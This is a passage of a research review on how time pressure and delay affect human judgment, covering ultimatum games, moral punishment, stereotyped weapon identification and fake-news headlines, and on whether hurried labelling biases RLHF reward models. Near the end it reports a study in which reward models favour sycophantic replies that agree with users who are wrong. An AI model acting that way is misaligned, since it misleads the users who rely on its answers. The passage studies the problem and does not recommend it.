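Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, also found fewer rejections in the ultimatum game after a delay. In a follow-up study, people reported more satisfaction and less disappointment after waiting, which seems to support the idea that their mood improved and they became more forgiving. But the rise in satisfaction can't explain why rejections fell, because people who felt more satisfied were more likely to reject the offer. The relationship between disappointment and rejection was more complicated.

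Neo and colleagues found no effect of delay in the investment game (also called the trust game). If waiting simply made people think harder about their own earnings, they should have returned less money after a delay. A delay that weakens anger would have little effect on their choices, because players who have received money have little to be angry about.

*Reciprocity under Brief and Long-Time Delays* (Gagnon and Noussair, 2020) reports a similar asymmetry over a longer period. In three experiments, workers learned their wage and chose how much effort to make either within a few hours or several weeks later. Better-paid workers usually make more effort in such experiments, but this relationship weakened over time, apparently because of the low-paid workers. Resentment at low pay may therefore fade faster than gratitude for good pay, though after several weeks people may also remember less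 clearly how their wage made them feel.

### Punishment under time pressure and after a pause

If people reject unfair offers mainly out of anger, other kinds of punishment should also be more common under time pressure and less common after a wait. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, call this the intuitive-morality account. On this view, people's first impulse is to punish selfish behaviour, and they consider the cost only when they deliberate. Under the rival deliberate-morality account, their first impulse is to save their money, and they will pay to punish someone only after deliberating.

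Earlier studies of the ultimatum game found conflicting effects of delay. Philippsen and colleagues cite four in which a delay reduced rejections and one in which it increased them. They also object that a responder's single choice to accept or reject doesn't separate her willingness to punish from her willingness to cooperate. They therefore used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player could pay to punish the other after seeing what the other had done. In the first experiment, each cent spent on punishment took ten cents from the partner. Participants played 20 rounds, each with a new partner. A computer controlled the partners, half of whom cooperated and half of whom defected, but participants learned this only at the end.

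Philippsen and colleagues define moral punishment as a cooperator's punishment of a defector. They call it hypocritical when a defector punishes another defector, and antisocial when a defector punishes a cooperator. Some people also punish after both players have cooperated, when they have no obvious reason to. The researchers treat this as a general tendency to punish whatever happens, and use its rate, *b*, to correct the other rates. If cooperators punish defectors at a rate *r*, then

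*r* = *P* + (1 − *P*) × *b*,

where *P* is the probability of specifically moral punishment. Rearranged, *P* = (*r* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

Because of this correction, a fall in moral punishment, *P*, can mean that people punish less selectively rather than less often. Suppose cooperators punish 60% of defectors whether or not they are in a hurry, but hurrying raises *b* from 5% to 15%. *P* then falls from 0.58 to 0.53, although cooperators punish defectors just as often as before.

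In the first experiment, 104 people had 5 seconds for each decision and 102 were told to take their time. In the second, 250 people had to pause for 30 seconds and deliberate before they could punish, while 258 could decide immediately. The table shows how each rule changed behaviour.

| Behaviour | 5-second limit | 30-second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Moral punishment | Less | More |
| Hypocritical punishment | No clear change | More |
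| Antisocial punishment | More | No clear change |
| Punishment whatever the other player did | More | No clear change |
| Cooperation | No clear change | Less |

The results for moral punishment support the deliberate-morality account. They match an earlier experiment by Mieth and colleagues, in which cognitive load reduced moral punishment and made people punish more indiscriminately. Careless clicking could explain part of the result under time pressure, because it would raise *b* and lower *P*. But it would also lower the corrected rate of antisocial punishment, whereas that rate rose under time pressure.

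The evidence is weaker than it looks from the reported p-values, which are all below 0.001 for moral punishment. The tests counted each person's 20 rounds as if they came from different people, which overstates the precision of the results. Philippsen and colleagues did not preregister the experiments. People took a median of 2.4 seconds to make the punishment decision with the 5-second limit and 3.5 seconds without it, so the limit made little difference to how long they took. The instructions to decide quickly or deliberate carefully may have mattered as much as the time itself.

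In the second experiment, people in the pause group cooperated less, even though they decided whether to cooperate before the pause. The cooperators in the two groups may therefore have differed, which matters because the researchers counted punishment as moral only when cooperators did it. If cooperators in the pause group had stronger views about fairness, they would have punished defectors more often even without a pause.

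### What people think about while they wait

In a third experiment, Philippsen and colleagues kept the 30-second pause but told 255 people to consider whether punishing would be profitable and how it would affect their own account. Another 272 were told to consider how fair the partner had been and whether the partner deserved punishment. Moral punishment was less common among those who thought about profit. They also cooperated less and punished cooperators more.

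Since both groups waited equally long, the wait alone can't explain the difference. Philippsen and colleagues conclude that the effect of deliberation depends on what people deliberate about, and that people left to themselves probably think more about fairness than about profit. The second conclusion is less secure, because the experiment had no group that waited without guidance. The instructions, especially the question of whether the partner deserved punishment, may also have suggested the desired answer. Still, people who had cooperated usually punished defectors, even just after considering their own profit.

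The cost of punishing may explain why a pause increased punishment in these experiments while delays reduced rejections in the ultimatum game. In the experiments with a pause, people could spend at most three cents on each punishment, whereas rejecting a €2 offer means giving up €2. People who think over their decision therefore have more reason to accept the offer than to withhold a three-cent punishment. The pause instructions also told people to consider whether and how to punish, while the Maastricht students spent their ten minutes on unrelated questions. Researchers could test this explanation by varying both the cost of punishment and what people do during the wait in the same experiment.

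The table arranges the results by length of wait, including Suter and Hertwig's earlier test of sacrificial dilemmas.

| Wait | Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, told to deliberate | Philippsen and colleagues | Paying a few cents to punish a defector | Cooperators punished more than with no pause |
| 3 minutes, deliberating or distracted | Suter and Hertwig | Sacrificial dilemmas | More people accepted harm as a means than under an 8-second limit |
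| About 10 minutes, filling in a questionnaire | Grimm and Mengel | Low ultimatum offers | Far more people accepted, but the sample was very small |
| 24 hours, playing for cash | Oechssler and colleagues | Unfair ultimatum offer | Slightly fewer rejections, possibly by chance |
| 24 hours, playing for lottery tickets | Oechssler and colleagues | Unfair ultimatum offer | Somewhat fewer rejections, on borderline evidence |
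| Several weeks, compared with a few hours | Gagnon and Noussair | Choosing effort after learning one's wage | Effort depended less on the wage, apparently because of low-paid workers |

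## Stereotypes, first impressions and false headlines

Hurrying makes people less accurate at social judgments that can be checked, such as whether a headline describes something that happened or whether the object in a photograph is a gun. This effect is clearer than the effect of hurrying on giving or on sacrificial dilemmas. Many of the extra mistakes are random, but some are biased, because people who haven't taken in the facts rely more on whatever they were already inclined to answer.

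### Guns, tools and faces

In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne published experiments in which people saw a photograph of a face and then, almost at once, a picture of a handgun or a hand tool, and had to say which object it was. They mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a White one, mainly when they had to respond quickly. Payne, Lambert and Jacoby (2002), in *Best laid plans*, then tracked how these errors changed as the time limit got shorter.

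They tested 97 students, none of them Black. Each face appeared for a fifth of a second and each object for a tenth of a second. The students identified 128 objects under each of three time limits, and the table combines their average error rates. An error fits the stereotype if someone calls a tool a gun after a Black face, or a gun a tool after a White face.

| Time limit | Errors that fit the stereotype | Errors that go against it | Control (*D*) | Bias towards "gun" (*A*), Black face | Bias towards "gun" (*A*), White face |
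|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 s | 5.8% | 4.7% | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.45 s | 15.9% | 12.1% | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 s | 22.4% | 18.7% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The last three columns are based on process dissociation, the method also used to separate two motives in sacrificial dilemmas. *D* is the probability that a person responds to the object, and *A* is the probability that she answers "gun" when she does not respond to it. She therefore calls a tool a gun with probability (1 − *D*) × *A*.

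The shorter limits greatly reduced control, but the gap in bias between Black and White faces stayed at about 0.1. That gap affects an answer only when control fails, which happened about 11% of the time under the longest limit and 41% under the shortest. The difference between the two kinds of error therefore grew from about 1 percentage point to almost 4, although the association between Black faces and guns did not get stronger. Similarly, a biased starting point in the drift-diffusion model matters more when people decide on less evidence.

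Most of the additional errors were still noise. Errors that went against the stereotype rose by 14 points and those that fitted it rose by 17, so about 55% of errors fitted the stereotype under every time limit.

The evidence that the bias stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that control dropped. Under the longest limit, students averaged fewer than two errors for each combination of face and object, which is very little data for estimating a bias. Students who had heard nothing about race showed no stereotyped pattern under that limit, with error rates of 5.3% and 5.4%. Everyone also started with the longest limit and ended with the shortest, so tiredness could have added to the errors. Payne's 2001 experiment avoided this problem by giving different people different deadlines, and its results were similar. In a dissertation on the task, Laukenmann says that the effect of race has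 been reliably replicated but that researchers still disagree about the processes behind it.

Trying to avoid the influence of race did not make up for the lack of time. Payne and his colleagues told one group that race could influence their answers and asked them to avoid this, and told another group to use race as a clue. The stereotype raised error rates by 1.5 points among students who had heard nothing about race, 2.7 points among those trying to ignore it and 4.5 points among those trying to use it. The 2.7-point effect doesn't differ significantly from either of the others. But the two groups that had heard about race, taken together, showed a larger effect than the group that hadn't (p < 0.03), so the warning may even have strengthened the stereotype's effect by drawing attention to race.

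People also differ in how much control they have to begin with. Payne (2005), in *Conceptualizing Control in Social Cognition*, found that automatic race bias was more likely to show in the behaviour of people with poor executive control, who are less able to direct their attention and keep to a task. This follows from the formula, because if two people have the same bias, the one who loses control more often will make more stereotyped errors.

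### True and false headlines

Political news is a harder test of whether time helps, because people may prefer a wrong answer that suits their side. On one view, people deliberate largely to defend their political identity, so thinking about a headline should make Democrats and Republicans disagree more. On the classical view, deliberation helps people tell whether a headline is true, whichever party the headline favours.

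Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, compared these views using the two-response method. They recruited 1,012 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 16 headlines that had appeared on social media. Eight were true and eight were false, and each set had four headlines that favoured Republicans and four that favoured Democrats. About 600 people first judged each headline's accuracy within 7 seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, then answered again with no time limit. The other 400 or so answered only once, at their own pace.

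After reconsidering, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The coefficients imply that the odds of calling a false headline accurate fell by about a third. For example, if people believed 30% of false headlines at first, they would believe about 23% after reconsidering. People were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their party, equally so in their first and second answers. In an earlier test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, people also distinguished true from false better when they could deliberate.

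Compared with the people who answered only once, hurried people believed more false headlines, whichever party the headlines favoured. They also believed fewer true headlines that went against their own party, so time may help people accept unwelcome facts as well as reject false claims.

Comparison with people who answered only once also shows that a quick first answer can influence the later one. For neutral headlines and those that went against their party, people who had first answered in a hurry were still less accurate on their second attempt than people who answered once. The two-response method therefore seems to understate how much people gain from having time at the start, at least for headlines. In the two-response experiments on economic games, the equivalent check was too weak to settle the question.

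Bago and his colleagues also avoided a selection problem like the one in the cooperation experiments. They had planned to drop answers from anyone who forgot the dot pattern, but people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test remembered the dots better, so this would have left a sample of better reasoners. The researchers kept all the answers instead, and the results were much the same either way.

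The experiment doesn't establish that people used the extra time to reason their way out of a tempting false belief. The 7-second limit was the average time other people had taken to read a headline, so slower readers may have answered before they finished. Some people may also have guessed. Guessing "accurate" half the time would increase belief in false headlines, which most people normally reject, but would barely change belief in true headlines if only slightly more than half of people normally believe them. That would produce the same lopsided result. The cause may not matter in practice, since people who have read the whole headline and stopped guessing do judge it better.

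### Impressions with no correct answer

No one can look up how likeable a stranger is or what grade an essay deserves. Researchers can still detect errors in these judgments by changing something that should not affect them. For example, if people like a stranger more when they read about her good qualities before her faults, the order has influenced them, since the facts are the same. Psychologists call this a primacy effect. Similarly, if graders consistently give identical essays different grades depending on the ethnic background of the supposed author, they are biased.

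In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) proposed that time pressure strengthens both kinds of error because someone who needs an answer soon settles on an early one and becomes less aware of other explanations or conflicting evidence. They called this "epistemic freezing" and predicted that it would also strengthen anchoring, in which people's numerical estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen. Their three experiments involved 200 high school students and 144 women training as teachers, who were of Ashkenazi or Sephardi Jewish origin.

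The theory also led Kruglanski and Freund to expect that people would freeze less when they feared that others would evaluate their judgment and find it wrong. They expected time pressure to affect these people more, presumably because someone with no fear of being wrong will settle on an early answer even when she has time to look further. If so, giving people longer will do little unless they also have a reason to be careful.

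A follow-up, *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, describes three more experiments on first impressions. In one, the researchers varied both the time pressure and how much a mistaken judgment would harm the person being judged. The results of all three strongly confirmed the hypotheses and agreed with the 1983 findings. Agreement between a few early experiments is encouraging but limited evidence, as the research on sacrificial dilemmas showed.

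### When more time can correct an answer

Extra time can't help someone who doesn't know what she would need to know. Let *k* be the share of people who know enough to answer a question correctly, and *d* the chance that one of them works out the answer in the time available. Everyone else answers by habit or guesswork and is right with probability *g*. The share of correct answers is then

*kd* + (1 − *kd*) × *g*.

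Suppose that *g* is 0.4 and that more time raises *d* from 0.5 to 0.9. If 80% of people have the knowledge, correct answers rise from 64% to 83%. If only 20% have it, correct answers rise from 46% to 51%, because extra time doesn't help people who lack the knowledge.

The formula may also explain why deadlines usually hurt judgment more than enforced delays help it. People who choose their own pace often stop once they have an answer they trust, so *d* is already close to its limit and making them wait adds little. Isler and Yilmaz found this pattern with reasoning questions, and the brief training that did raise scores in their experiment may have worked by increasing *k*. The headline experiment is consistent with this pattern, because the more accurate answers came from people who could answer at their own pace rather than people who had to wait.

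Hurrying therefore lowered accuracy fairly consistently on judgments that can be checked, including those about reasoning questions, pictures of objects and headlines, whereas its pooled effects on cooperation, giving and sacrificial dilemmas are close to zero. The comparison somewhat favors the checkable judgments. The gun experiments used limits of less than a second, far stricter than the usual 10 seconds in a public goods game. The estimates for giving and sacrificial dilemmas also come from dozens of studies, many of which failed to find what earlier ones had reported. A few successful experiments on headlines and first impressions have not yet been retested as extensively.

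Part of the difference lies in the questions themselves. A person who would contribute $3 to a shared pot after five seconds and $2 after a minute has changed her answer, but not necessarily corrected it. She may have misread the payoffs at first, which is a factual error, or clicked the wrong amount, which is an error by her own standards. More time can correct both. But if she understood the game and meant both answers, she weighed her own interest against the group's differently each time, and the payoffs don't determine which weighing was better. There is also no reason to expect other people to change their answers in the same direction when they think again.

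People don't always think the slower answer is better. *Deciding to be authentic* reports five preregistered experiments on when people think a decision should rest on intuition. In the first, 654 participants recommended intuition for some kinds of decision and deliberation for others. The proposed explanation is that people associate intuitive choices with authenticity, and so favour intuition where being true to oneself matters. These opinions about how to decide don't show that intuitive choices turn out better, but they are a reason not to assume that a considered answer to a question of value is correct just because it came later.

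### A reply that should be accurate and kind

Many everyday judgments combine a question of fact with a question of value. Suppose a man asks strangers online whether his dog would have survived if he had taken it to the vet a day earlier. One person warmly reassures him, falsely, that nothing could have saved it. Another correctly replies that earlier treatment often works but that the signs are easy to miss, an answer that is harder to read.

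A vet and a shopkeeper each have to pick the better reply. In a simple model, each of them rates a reply from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for kindness, and gives it an overall score of

*w* × accuracy + (1 − *w*) × kindness,

where *w* is the weight that the person puts on accuracy. Both of them use a weight of 0.5. The table shows how they might rate the replies.

| Judge | Comforting reply: accuracy, kindness | Overall | Truthful reply: accuracy, kindness | Overall |
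|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet, in a hurry | 8, 9 | 8.5 | 8, 6 | 7 |
| Vet, after a minute | 2, 9 | 5.5 | 8, 6 | 7 |
| Shopkeeper, in a hurry or after a minute | 8, 9 | 8.5 | 8, 6 | 7 |

With a minute to think, the vet remembers that the illness is treatable and switches to the truthful reply. The shopkeeper doesn't know this, so he chooses the comforting reply however long he takes. A second vet who notices the same mistake but sets *w* at 0.2 also stays with the comforting reply, which she scores at 7.6 against 6.4. She does so because she cares more about sparing the man's feelings, not because of a factual error that more time could correct.

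Someone who saw only the choices might conclude that reflection had made the first vet care less about kindness, although her weights never changed. Separate ratings of accuracy and kindness would show what happened, but only if people can judge the two separately. The vet may decide that a comforting falsehood isn't kind after all and lower both ratings. Kindness also depends partly on how the man would feel on reading each reply. The vet and the shopkeeper could both be wrong about that, and the best way to check is to ask him.

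## The argument from these experiments to human feedback labels

Suppose an AI developer had asked the vet for a feedback label. Her choice would have depended on whether she had a minute to think. Some AI researchers expect haste to distort feedback data more generally. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that people are more prone to cognitive biases under conditions such as time pressure, and that AI systems can inherit those biases through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on people's preferences. To get from the experiments to the claim that labels would come out systematically different if people took longer, one needs four premises:

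1. Taking more time changes how a labeller thinks about the replies.
2. The change favours some replies over others in a consistent direction.
3. Labelling resembles the experiments closely enough for their results to apply.
4. The difference survives when a developer trains one reward model on many people's labels.

### Whether more time changes how a labeller thinks

Giving someone more time can mean lifting a tight deadline or making them wait when they already set their own pace. The experiments mostly support the idea that tight deadlines affect judgment, since short limits led to more mistakes on reasoning questions while enforced waits did little to prevent them. The first premise is therefore most plausible for labellers whose time limits are too short.

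Some labellers apparently work under time pressure. In a survey of data workers by the American trade union CWA, more than half of those who receive an estimated time for each task felt that it is often too short to do the task accurately. The survey did not measure how their labels would change without these deadlines. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes guidelines for people who graded answers from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. In some cases they could rely on what they knew or a quick web search, without a "rigorous fact check". One training example concerned the dosage of a blood pressure drug.

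With more time, a labeller could look up a fact such as a drug dose. Most participants in the experiments had nothing to look up, so extra time might matter more for labelling factual answers than it did in the laboratory. But labellers who are told they need not check facts may not check them, however much time they have.

More time also can't reveal a preference the labeller doesn't have. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which had lawyers compare AI answers to legal tasks, allowed no ties and told them to choose even if it felt "like a coin toss". Such labels will often change on a second look, whether or not the labeller has thought any harder. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their comparisons after three days, they preferred the same reply only 68% of the time. If a study found that a third of labels changed after a longer look, ordinary inconsistency might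 therefore explain all of the changes.

### Whether the change has a direction

The experiments give little reason to expect slower labellers to have systematically different values. Hurrying people had little average effect on how much they cooperated or gave, or on their responses to sacrificial dilemmas. It had a more consistent effect on their answers to questions with correct answers. If haste biases labels in one direction, it probably does so by making labellers misread replies or misjudge whether they are true.

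The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common errors in human feedback: people find longer answers more helpful, and they prefer fluent answers that are wrong. A hurried labeller might rely more on length and fluency, because she can see them at a glance but needs time to find a false claim. That is a reasonable guess, but the existence of these biases doesn't show that haste makes them stronger. Someone who reads both replies slowly may still be impressed by the longer one, and a hurried labeller could even favour the shorter one because she can finish reading it.

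Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that answers that look careless can be biased in one direction. They analysed a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The half of raters who were less consistent across similar requests rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Dropping the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

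The analysis did not compare quick and slow ratings, so it does not show that haste makes people more permissive, even if haste does make them inconsistent. The scale by itself could also produce part of the link between high ratings and consistency. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so her ratings will tend to be consistent even if she is no more careful than anyone else.

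### How labelling differs from the laboratory tasks

Some labels take about as long as a decision in a public goods game. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took about 10 seconds to read a caption and rate how well it fitted an image. Comparisons of AI replies usually take minutes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) recorded 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes, for a simple choice between two long replies to a difficult question about a document. In *EstLLM* (2026), 74 students each compared 24 pairs of short conversations in a median of 2 hours and 24 minutes, or 6 minutes a pair. Subjective labels for single quotations took a little under 2 minutes each in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025).

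These times are far longer than the half a minute or so that even delayed decisions took in most cooperation experiments. But a labeller with several minutes can still be in a hurry. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a newspaper's account of a woman who rated Google's AI products and felt pressured to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had up to 20 minutes, but some tasks included documents of over 100 pages, which they could skim or search.

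Reading takes up much of this time. At four words a second, a person needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word replies, before checking anything. In the games, people usually read the rules before the clock started, so a deadline mostly reduced their time to think. A labelling deadline can also reduce their time to read. The headline experiment is closer to labelling, since slower readers may not have finished before the 7-second limit. Some of the giving experiments are also closer, since hurried people in them were swayed by whichever payoff they saw first. A labeller who runs out of time may compare only the opening paragraphs.

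The experiments also differ from labelling in what is at stake. A player who contributes to a shared pot gives up her own money, and the social heuristics hypothesis is about how people handle that sacrifice. A labeller usually earns the same whichever reply she prefers, so the hypothesis makes no prediction about her choice. Her pay may still affect her speed. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) describes paying evaluators for each pair they judged, to encourage careful work. Paying per pair also rewards faster work.

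In most experiments, people do the task once, but labellers do it repeatedly. People who compared replies for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) did 20 pairs in a session, and someone who labels for a living may do thousands. Many labellers also have training or relevant expertise. Annotators for the dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) received written guidelines, and they needed relevant degrees for scientific questions and work experience for programming ones.

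Practice could make haste less harmful, because experienced labellers may make fewer mistakes, as players did in the later rounds of one public goods game. It could also give full-time labellers habits that a one-off participant lacks, such as checking first whether a reply followed every instruction, or treating neat formatting as a sign of quality. Their quick answers would then reflect these habits rather than everyday intuitions about fairness or harm. Extra time might matter mainly when the habit is a bad one that they drop when they read closely. Experiments on newcomers can't show whether sound or bad habits are more common.

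The third premise is therefore weak for the economic games and sacrificial dilemmas and somewhat stronger for the headline experiment. If contributing to a shared pot is too unlike labelling for positive results to carry over, null results don't carry over either, so finding that hurrying doesn't change contributions doesn't show that it leaves labels unchanged.

### What noise does to a reward model

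The fourth premise depends on how a reward model learns from labels. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the model gives each reply a reward *r*, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is the logistic function of the difference:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

The reward difference therefore equals the log-odds, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)). If 70% of labellers prefer A, the model learns a difference of 0.85. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains that, with enough data, this procedure recovers the true rewards if the labels follow the formula.

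*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) represents a labeller's ability by a number *β* that multiplies the reward difference between two replies. At *β* = 0 the labeller guesses, and as *β* grows they almost always pick the better reply. If haste only adds noise, it lowers *β*. Lowering *β* from 1 to 0.58 reduces the log-odds of choosing reply A from 0.85 to 0.49, and the probability from 70% to 62%. Labellers would still choose A more often than not, and the same holds for any other reply they would have favoured without time pressure.

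*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* argues that this kind of noise does limited harm because a reward model only needs to rank replies correctly. Smaller reward differences give the AI system a weaker push towards the better replies, but the developer can compensate by training harder on the rewards. The developer also needs more labels, because a 62% preference is harder to tell from an even split than a 70% one.

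Tests with artificial noise mostly agree. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting 25% of the labels lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84.3% to 80.4%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers simulated noise that flipped a third of 300,000 labels. Larger models still brought the expected improvement, though the researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. Noise does harm training when it is heavy enough. In a small simulated task in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a slight increase in noise did no damage, but halving *β*, which lowers the share of correct labels from 90% to 75%, made the trained system worse.

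### What bias does to a reward model

Bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of choosing one kind of reply. Suppose that 55% of unhurried labellers prefer the shorter of two replies, a log-odds of 0.20, and that haste adds 0.40 to the log-odds of choosing the longer one. The log-odds of choosing the shorter reply fall to −0.20, so only 45% choose it, and the reward model learns to rank the longer reply higher. The table compares this bias with the noise in the previous example. Each figure is the share of labellers who choose the reply that most unhurried labellers prefer.

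| Reply that unhurried labellers prefer | No hurry | Haste adds noise | Haste adds bias towards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shorter one, clearly | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| The longer one, clearly | 70% | 62% | 78% |
| The shorter one, narrowly | 55% | 53% | 45% |

In the first row, noise and bias have nearly the same effect, so a researcher who saw only that kind of pair could not tell them apart. In the second row their effects differ, because noise weakens a preference for the longer reply and bias strengthens it. A bias of 0.40 reverses a majority for the shorter reply only when that majority is less than 60% of unhurried labellers, so reversals occur only where people are nearly evenly split.

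Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how much bias remains after a developer combines many labels. They study labellers under emotional strain, but the same arithmetic applies to haste. If a share *f* of the labels comes from affected people, and their probability of preferring A rises by *δ*, the overall preference for A rises by *f* × *δ*. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more labels in the same way makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

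That shift changes the reward difference by 0.12, but training can magnify it. Developers usually penalize the AI system for moving away from its earlier behaviour, with a penalty of strength *λ*. In the ideal case, changing the reward difference by Δ*r* multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by exp(Δ*r*/*λ*). If *λ* is 0.1, an illustrative value, a change of 0.12 makes those odds 3.3 times as high. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that their inputs are also illustrative and that nobody has measured the effect in real training.

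*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that this magnification can happen with sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The researchers used reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions in which the user suggested a false answer. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, choosing from a larger number made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Their theoretical analysis traces higher rewards for agreement to labellers who favour it, but they did not test whether those labellers were in a hurry.

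### When noise is uneven

Noise preserves the order of replies only if it affects all labels about equally. Suppose half of the labellers know the subject and choose the accurate reply 80% of the time, while the other half are misled by a confident but false reply and choose the accurate one 30% of the time. Overall, 55% of labels favour accuracy. If haste lowers the first group's rate to 65% and leaves the second group's unchanged, the overall figure drops to 47.5%. The reward model then learns to favour the false reply, even though haste has not biased anyone and the first group still prefers the accurate one.

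*PEBS* (2026) makes the general point that pooling labels this way fits an average rater who may not match any individual. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a common remedy is to estimate a separate *β* for each person. That helps if the dataset records who gave each label and each person is about equally reliable on every kind of reply.

Reliability probably varies between replies. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous requests draw more disagreement, although many methods for handling noise assume that the noise is uniform. In the invented example below, haste makes labellers worse at noticing accuracy but not at noticing friendliness. The reward model learns from pairs that differ in only one of these qualities, then scores a pair that differs in both.

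| Pair of replies | Share choosing the first, no hurry | Share choosing the first, hurried |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate, or less accurate | 73% | 60% |
| Friendlier, or less friendly | 65% | 65% |
| Accurate but cool, or friendly but inaccurate (the model's prediction) | 60% | 45% |

In the first row, the hurried labellers still prefer accuracy, but less reliably, so the model gives accuracy less weight than friendliness. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports simulations in which noise that depended on an item's features was harder to filter out than uniform noise and led to worse results. Such noise partly replaces the second premise, because haste doesn't have to push any labeller towards friendly replies if it hides some qualities more than others.

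### The case for a systematic difference and the case against

There is a good case that hurried labels differ systematically from unhurried ones, and it doesn't depend on people being intuitively generous or averse to harm. A labeller sees at once that a reply is long, fluent and confident, but needs effort to discover that it is wrong. Labellers who hurry will therefore miss errors more often than they miss good style. Since they read the same kind of text under similar limits, they will tend to miss the same errors, and training will favour replies that look right.

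The best objection to this argument is that missing an error need not favour either reply. If short and long replies contain errors equally often, labellers will miss errors in both, which only makes the labels noisier. The argument holds only if errors are more common in replies that look good, or if labellers give style more weight once they stop checking for errors. Either could be true, but each needs its own evidence.

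Delay may not make a systematic difference to labels, because labellers already take minutes over a comparison, and those who set their own pace may gain little from a longer wait. Large mistakes may also be obvious enough to outweigh many small biases. Shapira and colleagues show that a type of reply can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward if its rare losses are decisive. For example, if longer replies win nine comparisons with 55% of the labels and lose one with 5%, their average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.11).

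But this case assumes that labellers choose their own pace and that nearly all of them catch the decisive errors. Neither is true of labellers who have a quota and are grading unfamiliar medical answers. Common ways of cleaning data could make the problem worse. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five labels for each pair and kept the three that agreed most. This removes careless labels, but if only one labeller in five took the time to find a mistake, it could remove her label too.

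On balance, the case for a difference is stronger when people judge long replies with checkable claims under a binding time limit, and weak when they judge short replies or matters of taste at their own pace.

### Different labels and better labels

Even if slower labels differ from faster ones in a consistent direction, they may not be better. Researchers often judge labels by whether people give the same answer again, but a labeller who always picks the longer reply would pass that test without judging quality. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". She may rate replies very consistently, even when the developer wanted to know which reply was emotionally supportive. With more time she might apply her own reading more carefully and agree with herself more often, without getting any closer to what the developer asked. For the same reason,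 Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

Selecting for consistency makes a test cleaner, but it can also discard close comparisons, where extra thought is most likely to change people's minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested AI models only on pairs where someone had called one reply "much better", because the slight preferences were less stable.

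Which label is better also depends on what the developer wants to predict. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting* gave its evaluators a time limit to imitate users who judge replies quickly. A quick label may be the more accurate one for predicting which reply a user will like on first reading, but her first impression is a poor guide to whether she will still be glad of the advice after acting on it.

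For factual claims, a developer can check the quick and slow labels against a reliable source. For questions of value, the developer could show labellers their own quick and slow choices, with the reasons they gave for each, and ask which they stand by. Labellers should not know which choice was slow, since they may favour it merely because they think careful answers ought to be right.

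## What has been measured on quick and slow labels

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied how long people took to compare language-model replies. The closest evidence comes from two experiments that set time limits on other kinds of choices and trained algorithms on the results. In one, an algorithm trained on hurried film choices seemed to more strongly favour recommendations from people of the user's own race or gender. In the other, about unavoidable car crashes, hurrying mostly made people's choices less consistent. Most other studies only record how long people take, which doesn't show how their answers would change if they had more time.

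### Films chosen in a hurry

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a real review and a recommender whose randomly assigned name suggested their race and gender. The rushed group had 5 minutes, which the instructions described as not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The other group had 15 minutes, described as plenty, and a clock that counted in minutes.

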